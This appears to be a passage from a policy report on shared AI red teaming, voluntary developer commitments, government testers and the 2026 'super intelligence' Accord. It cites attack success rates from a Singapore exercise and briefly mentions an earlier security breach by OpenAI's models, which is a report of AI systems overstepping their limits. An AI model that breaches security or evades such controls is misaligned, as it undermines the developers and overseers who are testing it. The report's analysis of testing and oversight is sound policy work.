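| Microsoft's alliance | Microsoft | Labs choose their research, Microsoft its tests | Depends on what each side publishes | No testing on offer |
| Gray Swan's public Arena | Sponsors, including developers | Gray Swan and its partners | The public, in summary | One start-up sponsored the 2026 contest |
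| Singapore's sandbox | The company, perhaps with part funding | The company | The company and its tester | Yes, for applications only |

### Proprietary information

A red team needs to know how a system works, and a developer may not want to share that with people who also work for its competitors. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, would gain a lot from pooling what they know, but they also have the most to lose because they compete so closely. The 2020 report therefore advises keeping a shared team's scope narrow and sharing at least the information that is not proprietary.

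Existing arrangements mostly deal with the problem by restricting what people see. Gray Swan keeps unprotected models in private arenas, Singapore keeps results confidential, and DEF CON published conversations without developers' names. These restrictions make developers more willing to take part but also remove much of the benefit of pooling. If the team finds a new type of attack on one member's model and cannot tell the other members, they remain exposed to it.

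The 2020 report proposes sharing AI incidents through a neutral third party, which would work with each company under a nondisclosure agreement and remove identifying details before sharing anything. A shared red team could do the same with its findings. It might wait until the affected developer had fixed the flaw, then describe the attack to the other members without naming the developer, though in a group of only three or four they could probably guess.

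### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an appendix to the 2020 report explains how American law might apply to AI developers. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. They judge most others by their overall effect on competition, considering the business involved and the restriction's history and purpose.

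A safety motive is not a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. For example, AI developers could not justify an agreement to delay their models merely by showing that the delay made people safer.

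Competitors may still work together where this helps consumers. According to the appendix, American authorities weigh benefits such as shared know-how and economies of scale against harms such as higher prices, slower progress or more uniform products. Splitting the cost of a red team is an economy of scale, so there is a reasonable case for allowing it. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" concludes that joint work can benefit consumers if companies have the right procedures, but does not specify them.

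The ten members in the invented example could most easily shorten their queue by telling each other their planned release dates and agreeing to take turns. That would give competitors sensitive information and might amount to an agreement to hold back products. The independent third party that Hua and Belfield suggested would reduce this risk. Each developer would give its release date only to the testers, who would arrange the schedule. The testers would have to keep the dates from the other developers, because competitors can break the law through an intermediary as well as directly.

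### Uniform methods

A shared team can also give every member the same blind spot. The 2020 report warns in a footnote that collaboration could make methods too similar and create a false sense of security.

In another invented example, ten developers' models all have the same hidden flaw. If each developer has its own red team with a 40% chance of finding the flaw, and the teams work independently, about four will find it on average. The chance that all ten miss it is only 0.6% (0.6^10). Now suppose the ten developers share one team with an 80% chance of finding the flaw, and it uses the same method on every model, so it finds the flaw in all of them or in none. On average, the shared team would find the flaw for twice as many developers. But the chance that everyone misses it would be 20%, over 30 times higher than with separate teams, and all ten would then have a reassuring report from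 an expert team.

A second Singapore exercise suggests where such a blind spot might lie. In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries attacked the same seven applications in English and in a language from their own region. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) found that attacks exploiting the way models break text into small units succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in the regional languages. Attacks that relied on social and cultural norms succeeded more often in English (38%) than in the regional languages (26%). Vietnamese testers quickly found an approach that worked in their own language, but it worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Because the applications were simulated, the exact rates may not carry over to commercial products. Still, a shared team that worked only in English could have missed the same weaknesses in every member's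 product.

Singh and colleagues oppose standardising red teams for a similar reason. Military red teams work outside normal procedures because their job is to notice what those procedures miss. But developers need some common tests to compare results. Of the 27.6 person-weeks that each member gets in the first example, a pool might spend eight on the same tests for every member and leave the other 19.6 to testers who choose their own approach. These could include some testers from outside the pool who have not seen how the regular team works.

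## What did developers later promise, and did they keep to it?

Since 2023, leading AI developers have promised governments to red-team their models and, in vaguer terms, to share what they learn. None of these promises commits them to pooling their testers. By the end of 2024, only five of the 16 companies that signed the best-known set of promises had published enough to show that they did both internal and external red teaming.

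### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The first one listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies agreed to draw on independent experts and to pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools and physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.

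This goes further than the 2020 recommendation, which a company could follow by having its own staff test for risks it chose itself. The promise on sharing methods is looser. Each company would set up or join a forum to develop and adopt "shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety", which could include standards for red teaming. The forum "can" pass on information about new risks and set up technical working groups, but is not required to. The text does not mention sharing tools or testers. Each company tests its own models at its own expense, and none promises to help a developer that cannot afford to.

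A scope clause narrows the promises further. Promises about particular models cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier" (the text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2). Suppose a single score could measure a model's power, and the best released model scores 100. A signatory that releases a model scoring 105 has promised to red-team it. A start-up that improves its model from 60 to 80 would have no such obligation, even if it had signed. Nor would a large company that releases a cheap version scoring 95, however many people use it. The clause makes sense if the main worry is new and dangerous abilities, but it hardly applies to the smaller labs that a pooled team was meant to help.

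Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which compares a new model with the signatory's own best model instead of the industry's. A signatory would therefore have to red-team a new model that surpassed its own previous best, even if another company's model was still stronger.

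The new clause can therefore bind a developer far behind the frontier, but it provides no money or staff for the outside testing. The September text is also softer in places. For example, companies need to consider the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

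### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a more international set of promises at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the first 16 signatories included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China, and others had joined by February 2025.

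The signatories again promised internal and external red teaming, this time "for severe and novel threats". On sharing, they now promised only "to work toward information sharing" and named no forum for it, although they also agreed to contribute to emerging best practice. AGORA's copy of the text (2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In the example above, a model scoring 100 would now count, but the start-up's model, which scores 80, still would not.

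The Seoul text is firmer about what a company does with its test results. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Outside testing remained largely up to the companies, which were to consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate" in their risk assessments and explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part. Like the White House commitments, the Seoul text does not provide for a shared team.

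### Scoring the White House signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the official text, for a total of 480 scores across the companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (about 76%). All four then discussed the rest until they agreed.

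On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13%. The scores most relevant to red teaming were as follows.

| What the company had to show | Number out of 16 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red teaming | 8 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
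| Red teaming of all the listed risks | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Sharing non-public information with other companies | 9 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Scale AI |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 | All |
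| Membership of a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI |

A company that did red teaming could still score zero. Adobe had described internal red teaming of its image generator, Firefly, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because it was unclear which risks the testers had covered. They denied Amazon the point for covering all the listed risks because they found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They may have been more generous to Anthropic, since their short justification for its point mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication.

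All eight companies that got a point for external red teaming had contributed to the public exercise at DEF CON in 2023. Scale AI supplied the platform, and the other seven supplied models. Wang and colleagues cite the exercise and Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts as evidence for Anthropic's point. The exercise may also have counted for Cohere and Stability AI, which got no point for internal red teaming. If so, it helped two smaller developers meet a promise that they had not shown they could meet with their own staff.

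The scores for information sharing are weak evidence of whether companies shared their red-teaming methods. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Amazon and Anthropic got their points for sharing with other companies because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Membership gave these companies a place to share information, but it doesn't show that they told anyone how they test.

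The scoring is stricter than the 2020 recommendation in one respect. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this under that commitment, because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. By that rule, releasing a red-teaming toolkit for anyone to download would not count either, although Brundage and colleagues had asked for that kind of sharing.

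The study's main limit is that it scores what companies disclosed, and a company may keep a promise without publishing proof. Wang and colleagues note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required publication. This limit matters less for red teaming than for most of the other promises, because the first commitment also says that companies will disclose their red-teaming procedures in those public reports. But the reports are due only for models within scope. The study scored every company on its flagship model, but a July signatory whose best model was less capable than the industry's best could say that it owed no report.

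The companies' own accounts are somewhat more favourable. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out the commitments, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the magazine found evidence of progress on red teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing.

It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. This is plausible for red teaming, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all red-teamed models before they signed. The White House had no system for monitoring compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that future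 commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on it publicly.

### The question of influence

Three of the four institutional recommendations in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (red teaming, bounties and sharing information about risks or incidents) have close counterparts in the 2023 White House commitments. Several of the signatories had employed some of the report's 59 authors.

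The resemblance does not show that the report influenced the promises. Neither version of the White House text cites the report or any other source on red teaming, and by 2023 the idea could equally have come from cybersecurity or from what the companies were already doing. Wang and colleagues thank Miles Brundage, the report's first author, for discussions, but this connects him only with their scoring of the promises, two years after the companies made them.

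### Government testers

Government institutes come closer to a pooled red team than anything in the written commitments, because a single taxpayer-funded staff can test competing companies' models and learn from all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments. These agreements earned both companies their points for sharing with government. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early versions of their models to the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

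President Trump extended this approach in an executive order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access before release, but the signed order reduced this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also called for a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the tests cover only hacking, one of the five areas in the 2023 commitments.

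Small developers could not read the framework at first, so it was of little use to them. The White House planned to brief companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but would not say whether it would publish the document. Semafor noted in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that companies outside the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to opt in. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish it, in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

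Every developer named in these arrangements is large, because the institutes exist to find out whether the most capable models threaten national security or public safety. The pool proposed in 2020 would work for its members, so a start-up could ask it to check a medical chatbot for bad advice. But a government tester chooses its own priorities and has little reason to spend a month on a model that is weaker than dozens already on the market.

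Governments can also restrict each other's access. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK institute usually tests such models before release, but according to a *Politico* report described by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American officials had finished their own tests. A senior American official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

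If the report is right, the UK institute faced a delay, not necessarily a permanent ban. But a delay can defeat the purpose of testing before release. A pool that developers set up by contract would have firmer rights of access, at least to its own members' models, though a government could still ask those members to hold a model back.

### Outside evaluators and the 2026 Accord

In September 2026 OpenAI also promised to let outside groups test its models during training, when flaws may be easier to fix, instead of only before launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that the formal announcement ten days later named no partner and set no terms of access, although OpenAI was in talks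 with groups including METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated an earlier security breach by its models. Without terms of access, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping the promise.

The week before, Anthropic had said it would bring in staff from the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, more than 60 times the cost of the hypothetical six-person red team that ten developers might share. Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic's, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem, writing that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which existed yet.

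This statement is notable because a frontier developer is accepting the principle of shared funding. But its reason is evaluators' independence, which was also the University of Cambridge's main argument for a third party in 2021. Pooled money could make Anthropic's evaluators more independent without giving start-ups any access to them. To give start-ups access, the fund would have to accept small developers and charge them less than the full cost.

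Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, as Constantin notes. The category is aimed at the most capable models, so most small developers fall outside it, but a small firm that trained such a model would need skilled testers just as a large one does.

The latest American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

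- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The external auditor corresponds to the 2020 report's remaining institutional recommendation, third-party audits. An auditor might well use a red team, since the best way to test some controls is to attack them, but none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires red teaming.

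The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The first seven companies made a similar promise in July 2023, and four of them also signed the Accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start that the whole industry could join, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). If smaller developers joined, each would apparently have to find and pay its own auditor.

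The Accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board reviews by the January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, since whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline is a yes-or-no question. The quality of the audit will be much harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
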